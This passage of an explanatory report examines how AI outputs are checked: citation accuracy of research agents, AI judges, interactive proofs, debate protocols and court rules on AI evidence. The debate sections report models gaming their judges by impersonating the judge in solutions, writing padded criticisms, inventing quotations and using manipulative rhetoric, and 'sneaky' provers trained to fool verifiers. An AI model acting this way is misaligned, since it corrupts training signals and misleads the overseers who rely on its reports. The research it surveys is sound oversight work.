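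Partial credit is sensible for grading a long text, but a claim can't be partly certified. Someone who relies on the population figure for 2026 needs the date to be right as well, so the whole claim should fail if one qualifier is wrong.

### Finding the passage

A judge can assess only the text it receives. Ozturk and Aydiner tested their own system on 221 cases they had selected and found that in 118 of them (53%), the software had cut the passage containing the answer before the model saw it. After a repair, the software kept the passage in all 221. Because the cases were selected, the 53% doesn't estimate how often this happens elsewhere. Such a fault is hard to notice from outside, because a verdict of "not supported" is correct for the text the judge was given, even though the full source supports the claim.

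A checker should therefore distinguish between finding evidence against a claim, finding no such evidence, and failing to look properly. Similarly, the record format Ozturk and Aydiner propose requires a missing measurement to be recorded as missing, with a reason, and never as zero.

### Can an AI judge whether a source supports a claim?

People are too slow to judge thousands of citations, so researchers use software and test it on a sample that people have labelled. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, 2026) compared eight automatic scoring methods on several sets of human labels. A good result on one kind of text was evidently a poor guide to results on another. The best method on short factual claims was a small model trained to decide whether one text follows from another. Given a supported and an unsupported claim, it scored the supported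 one higher 90% of the time. On a set of long answers, it did so only 53% of the time, about the same as chance. A cruder method that measures similarity of wording scored 91% on the long answers and 69% on the short claims.

Large language models avoid such collapses, but raw agreement rates can overstate how well they do. Two judges who each label 90% of claims "supported" at random will agree on 82% of them on average (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. If two judges with the same 90% rate agreed on 91% of claims, their kappa would be (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5.

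On 160 items, Ding and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 agreed closely with each other but only moderately with the human labels. Their agreement with the human labels also varied by dataset. Errors in the human labels may explain part of the gap. Even so, a second AI's agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the two models may be making the same mistakes.

Judges do better when the evidence is a short quotation. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tests medical claims that a model has to back with word-for-word quotes. A program can search the source to confirm that a quote appears there, but a person or an AI judge still has to decide whether the quote supports the claim. Two people labelled the same 70 pairs of claims and quotes. They agreed with the AI judge on 91% and 89% of the pairs (kappas of 0.86 and 0.81), about as often as they agreed with each other.

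In all of those disagreements, the AI judge was stricter than the person. Both people accepted all 30 pairs that the judge had called fully supported, so there were no false acceptances, the kind of error that matters most for soundness. However, by the rule of three, 30 cases without an error still allow an error rate of up to about 10%.

People also differ over what counts as support. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) reports that AI judges agreed with one annotator on 80–90% of 102 claims. GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that the annotator accepted, apparently because it applied a stricter standard for overstatement. If a source says a drug "may help" and an answer says it "helps", reasonable people will disagree about whether the source supports the answer unless someone has set a standard beforehand.

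### How accurate are the citations in AI research reports?

"Deep research" agents search the web, often visiting hundreds of pages, and write long reports with citations. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer et al., 2026) tested 14 models on this kind of work, using 130 research questions. A program extracted each cited sentence and fetched the linked page. An AI judge then decided whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. The researchers had calibrated the judge by reviewing 50–100 of its verdicts.

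For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% led to relevant pages, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the cited sentences. All of GPT-5.4's links worked and 94% were relevant, yet the judge found support for only 48% of its cited sentences. A reader who only checked that a few links worked and looked relevant could miss that about half the citations in such a report don't support the claims attached to them.

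When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150, the share of supported sentences fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers suspect that the models mix up facts when they have to combine too many sources.

These figures probably overstate how much of the content is false. The judge failed a sentence if the page contradicted it, but also if the page didn't mention the fact or the judge was unsure. The program also applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage, though the model may not have meant it to cover all of them. Both companies have since released models that may cite more accurately.

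*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traces errors in AI-written reports to the agents that introduced them. In the systems it covers, some AI agents search, others write notes, and an "orchestrator" assembles the final report. The researchers checked each agent's sentences against the material it had received. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 85% of the errors in the final reports began with the orchestrator. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were statements that its material didn't support. The rest were citation mistakes, such as omitting the source of a correct statement.

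Agents that worked from one document at a time made far fewer errors. In MS-Agent, under 1% of sentences in single-document summaries were faulty, whereas AI-Q's summaries of everything a search had returned had a 62% error rate. These figures also come from an AI judge. Its verdicts matched people's on 76% of 50 sentences, so the percentages are rough, but the difference is too large for the judge's errors to explain.

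A research tool could make its citations much easier to check by including exact quotes from each source in its final report. Some quotes might still be missing context, since 4–6% of the extracts that Hirsch and colleagues examined had lost context they needed.

### Do people use the evidence they are shown?

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) studied how people decide what to do with a checker's report. They asked 208 people recruited online, who were not professional fact-checkers, to assess eight claims. For each claim, participants saw an AI's verdict and its stated certainty, and could open two evidence documents on the same screen. Two-thirds also saw a written explanation from the AI. Participants then chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

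In this study, 64% of people opened both documents for every claim, while in earlier studies only 10–28% clicked on links to outside sources. This result is also more encouraging than the experiment by Knor and colleagues, in which citations didn't make people significantly more willing to check. The convenience of having the text on the same screen may explain much of the difference.

But people accepted the AI's verdict 36% of the time when it was wrong, compared with 73% when it was right. Every group had access to the evidence, so the experiment can't show how much worse they would have done without it. The written explanations did not significantly change how often people followed the AI, but they reduced how much people read. Of the people who saw no explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55–57% of those who saw one. People seem to treat a fluent summary partly as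 a substitute for the evidence it summarises.

Warren and colleagues deliberately removed the names of the sources, and participants complained that they couldn't tell whom to trust. Some took statistics as a sign of quality, which is risky because a language model can add a plausible number to any sentence. This habit shows that people need help with the third question, whether the source is reliable.

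### What makes a scientific result reliable?

How well a scientific source supports a claim depends largely on how the researchers did the work. Four common practices each guard against a different problem.

Researchers preregister a study by filing a dated plan of what they will test and how, before they see the data. Otherwise they could run many tests and publish only the luckiest result. If the makers of a useless drug measure ten unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of looking like a success by accident, they have a 40% chance of at least one apparent success. A hundred such tests, which an AI agent could easily run in an afternoon, would raise the chance above 99%. A preregistered plan lets readers check whether the published test was the planned one, but it doesn't show that the plan was good or carefully followed.

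Releasing the data lets other people try different analyses and look for anomalies, such as the same patient appearing twice. Rerunning the released code shows whether the published numbers come from those data, which catches copying errors and invented results. It takes fewer resources than the other checks and is the easiest to automate. But a rerun reproduces any bug in the code, and neither releasing the data nor rerunning the code can show that the measurements were honest or accurate.

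In an independent replication, other people repeat the study and collect new data. This is useful because many initial positive results can be false. Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, and their studies detect 80% of the true ones. With a 5% false-positive rate, they get 80 correct positive results and 45 false ones, so 64% of their positive results are correct. If they search through ten outcomes in each study and the false-positive rate rises to 40%, they get 360 false positives, and about 18% of their positive results are correct.

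Now another team repeats every positive study, testing only the outcome that the first team reported. For the careful researchers, 64 true results and about 2 false ones are replicated, so 97% are correct. For the others, 64 true and 18 false results are replicated, so 78% are correct. Replication removes much of the error caused by selective reporting, but preregistering a study and then replicating it is far better than doing either alone.

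The calculation assumes that the two teams' errors are unrelated. If both use the same faulty instrument, or the same AI model to write their analysis code, the second study may repeat the first one's mistake.

### How strong a claim does the evidence allow?

Even good evidence may not support a claim as strong as the one a researcher makes. Li (2026), in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, argues that each claim requires a certain level of support, which depends on the field, and that a researcher may assert the claim only if the evidence reaches that level. Evidence that is enough for a strong claim is also enough for weaker versions of it, so an overstated claim can be weakened until the evidence supports it.

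Li's main example is Co-Scientist, a Google system that proposed existing drugs as possible treatments for acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Laboratory tests then showed that some of the drugs acted against certain leukaemia cells. Here is that result worded at four strengths, adapted from Li's levels:

| Wording | What it would take to support it |
|---|---|
| An AI proposed these drugs as candidates for treating the disease. | A record of the proposal and a plausible rationale |
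| Some of the drugs acted against certain leukaemia cells in the laboratory. | Controlled laboratory experiments |
| The drugs work by blocking a mechanism that drives the disease in general. | Experiments that alter the mechanism, repeated in many settings |
| AI has discovered new treatments for leukaemia. | Trials showing that the drugs are safe and effective in patients |

The reported evidence supports the first two. A headline writer would probably choose the fourth, and Li points out that a paper's title or press release can imply it even when every sentence in the text is properly limited.

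A system could avoid overclaiming by saying only that it had a suggestion, much as a conformal filter can meet its target by deleting everything. Li rules this out by asking for the strongest version of the claim that the evidence allows. The second wording is therefore right for Co-Scientist, since the first is weaker than the evidence allows.

The proposal is a theory with no supporting data, and much depends on who sets the requirements. Li offers a ladder of seven levels as a template and expects each field to adapt it. Some of the order is debatable. It places replication below evidence of cause and effect, but a single randomised trial can give good evidence that a drug causes an improvement before anyone has repeated the trial. The four wordings seem more useful than the ladder, since an editor could ask for them now without agreeing on any general scale.

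### "Discovered" and "solved"

Running a real experiment doesn't establish whether its result is new. Li writes that A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, was widely reported to have discovered 43 new materials. After a correction and further discussion, the safer claim is that it made a set of target compounds under stated conditions. Whether the compounds were new depended on identifying them correctly and comparing them with existing databases.

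OpenAI had similar trouble in October 2025, when its executive Kevin Weil posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed the problems as open, replied that "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that contained the solutions. Weil deleted the post.

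Part of the claim was well supported. GPT-5 had located papers that the keeper of the list had missed, which is useful, and anyone could confirm this by reading them. In that sense it had "found solutions". But the problems were not "previously unsolved", and that phrase gave the false impression that GPT-5 had done the mathematics. The evidence that they were unsolved was a label on a website, which recorded one person's knowledge of the literature.

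Claims of novelty are generally hard to support because they are claims that no earlier example exists anywhere. One old paper with an example refutes such a claim, but a search that finds none doesn't prove it, since the search may have missed something. A careful certificate would list the databases searched, the search terms and the date.

On 23 September 2026, Reuters reported Anthropic's statement that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen then said it had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

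This dispute is mostly about credit. The Copenhagen group says it has worked on the enzyme system for years, which if anything supports the claim that the system exists. The group's account is also compatible with "Claude helped". It undermines the stronger suggestion that Claude made the discovery independently, and it casts doubt on "novel" if that means nobody had known of the system before.

Repeating the laboratory work could confirm what the enzymes do, but not who found them first or what Claude had been told. Settling those questions would require dated laboratory notes from both sides and a full record of the information Claude received. An AI company that wants credit for a discovery should keep such a record from the start, because nobody can reconstruct it convincingly after a dispute begins.

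### When the original researchers check the AI's work

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. This meant the agents couldn't look up the answers the way GPT-5 had with the Erdős problems. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors, who were unusually well informed about the questions, rejected both results. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

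This supports the claim that agents can carry out the technical work of a research project, at least in these two cases, but not the claim that they can reach conclusions that experts in the subject will accept. Rerunning the agents' code could confirm the first claim but would be little evidence for the second, because an experiment can run perfectly and still fail to answer the question.

Two cases are too few to estimate how often agents fail. Researchers who have already worked on the same question may be hard on an approach that differs from their own, but they are still about the best possible judges. Most results produced by AI will never be checked by someone with that experience.

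## Can a weaker judge check a claim by questioning stronger AIs?

Whoever checks an AI's result will usually know less about the problem than the AI does, but can still learn a lot by asking questions. In an interactive proof, a checker with little computing power questions a powerful prover that it doesn't trust, then accepts or rejects the prover's claim. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in 1985. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) compares an ordinary written proof to a book, which a reader can check but can't question. Questions help because the checker can choose them at random after the prover has committed to an answer.

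### A sum checked with two random numbers

The best-known example is the sum-check protocol. Take g(x, y) = x + 2xy, where x and y can each be 0 or 1, and suppose a prover claims that the four possible values of g add up to 4. This is easy to check directly, because the values are 0, 0, 1 and 3. With 30 variables there would be over a billion values, and the protocol saves the checker from adding them up. All arithmetic is modulo 97, meaning that we keep only the remainder after dividing by 97.

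The prover first adds up g over the two values of y and sends the resulting formula, g(X, 0) + g(X, 1) = X + 3X = 4X. The checker confirms that the formula's values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed total (0 + 4 = 4). It then draws a random number from 0 to 96, say 5, and calculates 4 × 5 = 20. The prover now has to show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 20, a claim with one fewer variable.

The prover sends g(5, Y) = 5 + 10Y. The checker confirms that 5 + 15 = 20, draws another random number, say 7, and calculates 5 + 70 = 75. It then puts 5 and 7 into the original function, which it can do without the prover's help. Since g(5, 7) = 5 + 2 × 5 × 7 = 75, the checker accepts.

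Suppose the prover falsely claims that the total is 5. The formula 4X would fail the first check, so the prover has to send a different one, such as 3X + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 are 1 and 4. Two different formulas of this kind agree for at most one value of X, and 4X and 3X + 1 agree only at 1. If the checker draws 5, the prover has to defend a new false claim, that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) is 16. It gets one more chance to get lucky in the second round, so its chance of cheating successfully is at most 2/97, or about 2%.

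For n variables, none raised to a power above d, and a prime p in place of 97, a cheating prover succeeds with probability at most nd/p. With 30 variables, d = 1 and a prime near 10¹⁸, that is about three in 10¹⁷, and the checker needs only 30 short rounds and one calculation of g. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) verifies the protocol in Isabelle, a program that checks proofs.

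The bound applies to every prover, however capable, as long as the draws are unpredictable. A prover that knew the first draw would be 5 could send 47X + 76. Modulo 97, this formula passes the first check for the false total of 5 and also gives the correct value, 20, at X = 5. The prover could then answer honestly and pass every later check. This makes the transcript a problem as a certificate, because a third party who reads it later can't tell whether the checker drew 5 at random or agreed on it with the prover. They must either trust the checker or insist on random numbers from a source that neither side controlled.

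According to *State of the Art Report* (2023), Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that interactive proofs can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's size, however long the calculation takes. Computer scientists write this result as IP = PSPACE, where IP is the class of problems that have interactive proofs. The class is very large, but the theorem assumes the prover has unlimited computing power and covers only questions that are stated exactly.

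### Models that prove their own answers

*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) applies this theory to trained models. A self-proving model gives an answer and then tries to prove it to a fixed verifier written by a person. For example, the answer might be that the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 is 6. The proof could be that 6 divides both numbers and that 6 = 3 × 30 − 84. The equation means that any number that divides both 30 and 84 also divides 6, so no common divisor is larger.

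Amit and colleagues define a model's verifiability as the share of questions on which it convinces the verifier. If that share is 90% and the verifier accepts at most 1% of false answers, the model is right at least 89% of the time.

*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* proposes two training methods. In the first, the model learns to imitate transcripts of successful proofs. In the second, it interacts with the verifier, and training reinforces the outputs the verifier accepts. Amit and colleagues regard RLVR as an implementation of the second method, but the RLVR verifiers that rewarded bad answers lacked the soundness the paper's theory requires. According to a Papernotes summary of the paper, a model trained on annotated transcripts reached 96% verifiability on greatest common divisors.

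That task is very simple, and somebody had to know how to write a sound verifier for it. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) points out this dependence on hand-crafted verifiers and studies learned ones instead. A learned verifier can handle questions for which nobody can write exact rules, but its soundness has to be measured, and the measurement may not hold for an untested prover.

### Solutions written to be checked

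In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a small verifier to predict whether solutions were correct. They also trained a "helpful" prover to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept and a "sneaky" prover to write incorrect solutions that would fool it. During training, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool.

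People then checked solutions under time pressure. As training went on, they became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions and less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's. The method therefore produces both clearer solutions and more convincing false ones, so a reader who doesn't know which prover wrote a solution can't safely treat clarity as a sign of correctness.

Asking a model to be both right and easy to check can make it less accurate, a problem known as the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid this by leaving the problem-solving model unchanged and training a second model to translate its solutions into a form that is easier to check. The solutions became more readable without losing accuracy, but the paper does not measure how much this helps people, which it leaves to future work.

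### Debate

A judge who doesn't know what to ask could have a second AI look for the weak points. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training two AIs to argue over a question in front of a human judge. Each AI gives an answer, and they take turns making short statements. The judge then picks a winner, so one side's gain is the other's loss. The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, each AI's best strategy is to tell the truth as convincingly as it can.

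One of their examples is counting primes. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. She has to say how many are in each half of the range, and claims four below 8 and three from 8 to 15. Bob disputes the second count. Alice then claims two primes from 8 to 11 and one from 12 to 15, and Bob disputes the first count. She claims that either 8 or 9 is prime, Bob disputes that too, and she has to say which one. If she says 9, the judge only needs to notice that 9 = 3 × 3. Each step halves the range, so even a range of a billion numbers would take only about 30 steps.

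Irving and colleagues prove that debate can settle any problem in PSPACE with an ordinary efficient algorithm as the judge. A judge that can only check one AI's written answer is limited to NP, the class of problems whose true answers have short, easily checked proofs. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that the judge may need to check only a few places in the debate. The number of checks grows with the logarithm of the question's length, so doubling the length adds only a fixed number of checks.

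The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge never makes a mistake in its own small task. Irving and colleagues present the theorem as an analogy and say that whether debate works with people is an empirical question.

Debate also offers less protection than an interactive proof, even in theory. In the sum-check protocol, the verifier can catch a lying prover without help, whereas a debate judge relies on the opponent to find the lie and try to expose it. If both debaters are copies of one model, as they often are in experiments, they may share a misconception and never argue about it. The opponent's competence and effort are therefore part of the trusted base.

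### A flaw that nobody can find

Bob could win the debate about primes because he knew which count was false. But sometimes a debater can know that an argument is wrong without knowing where the error is. Suppose Alice claims that a number is prime. She divides its possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. For 8,051, Bob could quickly find the factor 83 and point to the range that contains it. But if the number is the product of two 300-digit primes, Bob can't find either of them. He can still be sure that Alice is wrong, because fast tests can show that a number is composite without finding its factors.

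If Bob guesses a range, he will probably pick one that contains no factor, and he will lose. Alice doesn't need to know where the factor is either. This is the obfuscated-arguments problem. In this example, Bob could show the judge the fast test instead, but in other cases he may have no alternative argument that the judge can follow. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) notes that such arguments arose naturally in experiments that Barnes described in 2020.

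One earlier response was *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023). Its protocols let an honest debater win with a realistic amount of computation, even against an opponent with far more. But the debaters have to write out the complete argument, not just the disputed part, in steps a person could judge.

In prover-estimator debate, Alice still divides her claim into smaller ones, but Bob now only has to estimate how likely each one is to be true, instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks an estimate she disputes and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that claim, and a person judges the final step.

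In the example with ten ranges, Bob can say that exactly one of the ten claims is false and that each has a 90% chance of being true. If Alice can't locate the factor, she will probably pick a true claim, for which Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she divides that range into ten and hides the flaw again, his next estimate will be off by about one point. Alice's reward is proportional to Bob's errors, so she gains very little from an argument whose flaw she can't find.

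Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can counter any dishonest Alice, on average over the questions, with computing power comparable to hers. He may need much more when she makes many claims at once, because the bound on his work includes a factor of 2³ᑫ for q claims. This factor is 512 for three claims but more than a billion for ten, so the theory needs arguments that divide into only a few parts at each step.

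To be sure of winning, an honest Alice must also be able to answer every smaller question that could come up, and her argument must be stable, meaning that small doubts about its parts create only a small doubt about its conclusion. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, that argument is fairly stable, because about a quarter of those studies would have to be overturned before the majority disappeared. A derivation with ten essential steps is less stable, because a 1% doubt about each step can add up to a 10% doubt about the conclusion. The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, which reduces its completeness but not its soundness. This may matter less than it seems, because a proof assistant is a better way to check many long derivations.

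An earlier preprint of the paper defined stability differently, and its main theorem was wrong. According to the July 2026 version, the last three authors found and fixed the error. The theorem would also be a good candidate for checking with a proof assistant.

### What happens when people judge debates?

In early experiments, Khan and colleagues (2024) had AIs argue about a text that the AIs could read and the judge couldn't. Debate helped both human and AI judges answer questions about the text. The task favored debate because the debaters could quote the decisive passage, so some of the benefit may have come from showing the judge evidence. Later in 2024, Kenton and colleagues found weaker and more mixed results for AI judges when no text was hidden.

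Studies often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer that may be right or wrong. *Confirmation bias* (2025) shows the danger of relying on one persuasive adviser, citing experiments in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result. Consultancy is also an easy method to beat, because researchers usually make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time.

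In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19 with help from GPT-4o. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptics. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used the newer Claude Opus 4.5 and had 507 people each make one judgement about a little-known scientific or technological development. In both studies, people chose between two answers before hearing from the AI and again afterwards.

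| Study | Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate helped in both studies, but consultancy didn't. Even after a debate, 30% of the judgements in the first study and 42% in the second were wrong, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. These error rates may be acceptable in a training signal that averages over many judgements, but they are far too high for certifying a single claim.

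In the study by Rahman and colleagues, the judges' confidence had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.335 after consultancy, where they heard one adviser, and 0.231 after debate. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, so the judges did worse than that after consultancy and only slightly better after debate. Debate's advantage over consultancy was larger for people with mainstream views (15.2 percentage points) than for sceptics (4.7 points, which was not statistically significant).

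Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate on one question improved answers to a related one. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. They describe this as a benefit that transfers, but their statistical test gave no evidence of a real effect (p = 1.0). Combining several people's verdicts looks more promising, since accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% when groups used weighted voting.

All of these debates were between AIs that simply followed instructions to argue. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when one side tries harder to manipulate the judge. In the study, 369 people decided who was guilty in short detective stories. In most of the debates, one side used a manipulative style, such as needless jargon, padding or fallacies. This raised its chance of winning by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether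 or not it was accusing the right suspect. The estimate is rough (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2 points), and no single style had a significant effect. The study also kept only debates in which the style had swayed at least one AI judge, so bad rhetoric may typically have a smaller effect.

The order of speaking seemed to matter more. People were right 63% of the time when the side with the correct answer spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Researchers can balance this out by showing the debate to different people in different orders, but that doesn't help a single user who reads one debate. People who cited physical evidence to explain their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. The evidence may have helped them, or more careful readers may have been more likely to mention it.

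### When a weaker AI is the judge

People can't judge enough debates to train a model, so developers would like a weaker AI to do it. The results so far depend heavily on the models. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. Most of the other AI judges gained little.

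In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a stronger model solved programming problems or visual puzzles, a copy of it criticised the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. Adding the critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairs of models, including Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 as the judge, and made no difference in the other two.

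In the three successful pairs, the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism and take it on trust. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the explanation is plausible and easy to test before relying on a debate.

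Where the critic helped, it mainly reduced the share of wrong solutions the judge accepted, by 7 to 10 percentage points. The judge rejected about as many correct solutions as before. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single independent criticism may be enough, and it takes less compute.

Training makes the judge's task harder, because the models learn what will fool it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind team trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to insert remarks impersonating the judge into its solutions. When training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained such remarks. Its accuracy fell while its rewards kept rising.

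When the model trained alongside a critic, it stopped relying on such tricks and the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model rewarded by an exact answer checker. It matters more that accuracy stayed near its peak, because someone without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. It won nearly every debate by writing long criticisms, which impressed the judge, until Kenton and colleagues limited their length. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution it was attacking. Some versions of the critic had instructions to confirm correct solutions, but training overrode these because it rewarded the critic only for winning. The researchers conclude that debate training will probably teach debaters to exploit the judge unless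 developers restrict them. Honest debaters were supposed to win because lies are hard to defend, but that gives little protection if the judge can't recognise a refutation.

### Who answers the last question?

Each of these protocols reduces a large question to a small one that the judge has to answer without help. In the sum-check example, the last question is whether g(5, 7) equals 75, and in the debate about primes it is whether 9 is prime. Anyone can answer these correctly. But a debate about whether a drug lowers blood pressure could come down to whether one patient's reading was really 128, and the judge can only consult the hospital's record or ask the nurse.

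Irving and colleagues recognised this limit, noting that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads or tails if the coin is never revealed. In their experiment, two AIs argued over a picture of a handwritten digit by revealing single pixels to a classifier that couldn't see the rest. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The debaters chose which pixels to show but couldn't fake them, whereas an AI that cites a hospital record from memory can fake it, so the judge needs to get the record from somewhere else. Cross-examination in court is limited in the same way, because it can expose a contradiction but can't recover an observation that nobody made.

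A judge's error rate in a debate can be higher than its average error rate, because the debaters choose where the dispute goes. Suppose a dispute could end at any of 1,000 small questions, and the judge would answer 990 of them correctly. If the last question were chosen at random, the judge would be wrong 1% of the time. But a dishonest debater that knows which ten questions the judge gets wrong will steer towards them, and the judge could then be wrong nearly every time. Stable arguments reduce this risk, because a conclusion that rests on many studies doesn't depend on one answer.

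Asking the same judge again won't remove a blind spot, though a judge with a different background may not share it. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, earlier guarantees by the same authors assumed both independent rounds and an idealised verifier. The paper tries to do without the idealised verifier.

Some questions depend on a judgement that no record can settle. Two doctors may agree on every measurement in a trial but disagree about whether a small fall in blood pressure is worth a persistent cough. A good debate could make sure that both knew about the cough and how common it was. If they still disagreed, neither verdict would show that the other doctor was mistaken, and whether the debate ended in "the benefit is worth it" would depend on which doctor judged it.

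## When may a court rely on an AI's output as evidence?

A court has to reach a verdict even when the evidence is incomplete and the experts disagree, so it has rules about which evidence a judge or jury may consider and separate rules about how strong the evidence must be. The American federal courts are a useful example because their rule-makers have been debating AI evidence since 2023 and have published most of the arguments.

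### Four decisions about one estimate

Suppose a bakery sues the maker of an oven that kept breaking down for a year. An AI system estimates from the bakery's accounts that the bakery would have sold $2 million of bread with a working oven. It actually sold $1.6 million. After subtracting the costs the bakery saved by baking less, the system puts the lost profit at $240,000. The bakery offers the system's report as evidence.

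The report is authentic if that system produced it from those accounts, as the bakery says, even if the report is completely wrong. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 901, the bakery needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find the report authentic, and the employee who ran the program could probably supply it.

The judge decides admissibility, which is whether the jury may see the report. The report must be relevant and, if the rules for expert opinion apply, the bakery must also show that the report is reliable. If the judge admits it, the jury decides its weight, which is how much to believe it. Jurors might accept the forecasting method but lower the figure because a rival bakery opened across the street that spring.

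The standard of proof is how strongly the evidence as a whole must support a party's case. In an ordinary civil case, the bakery must show that its claim is more likely true than not. It could win the first two arguments, persuade the jury that it lost exactly $240,000, and still lose the case because its own staff had damaged the oven.

### What Rule 702 requires

Under Rule 702, the party calling an expert witness must show the judge that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and applies them reliably to the case. The verdict requires the same standard of proof but concerns a different claim. A judge can find that a forecasting method is probably reliable without finding that the bakery probably lost $240,000.

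The test of reliability comes from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a 1993 Supreme Court case. The Court suggested asking whether the method can be tested and has been, whether other experts have reviewed it, what its error rate is, whether standards control its use, and whether the relevant field generally accepts it. Judges apply these factors flexibly, and a method need not satisfy every one.

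Someone could test the bakery's system by giving it the early accounts of other bakeries whose ovens kept working and comparing its forecasts with their later sales. The training data must not include those sales, or the test would measure memorization rather than forecasting.

The error rate has to be for the quantity in dispute. If the bakery would really have sold $1.8 million of bread, the forecast of $2 million is only about 11% too high. But the lost sales would then be $200,000, not $400,000, so the estimate of lost profit is double the correct figure. A vendor could truthfully advertise a small forecasting error for a system that is nearly useless for calculating damages.

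Standards would include a fixed version of the model, a record of its instructions and a rule for handling missing data. The criteria of peer review and general acceptance are harder for a chatbot to satisfy. Economists have established methods for estimating lost profits, but a chatbot's claim to have used one doesn't show that it did.

Finally, a good method can fail in a particular case. A system tested on supermarkets may not work for a small bakery, and one without data on the rival across the street will attribute all the lost sales to the oven.

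### What judges have done so far

In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a New York court considered a damages estimate similar to the bakery's. An expert witness in a dispute over a trust had used Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot, to check his calculations, but could not recall what he had asked it or explain how it worked. The judge asked Copilot a simple investment question on three court computers and got three slightly different answers, from about $948,000 to $951,000. For this and other reasons, the judge found the expert's damages calculation unreliable. He also held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence beforehand so that the court can examine its reliability.

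The differences were well under 1%, which might not matter much in a damages award. The expert's missing record was more serious because it left the other side with nothing to rerun or dispute.

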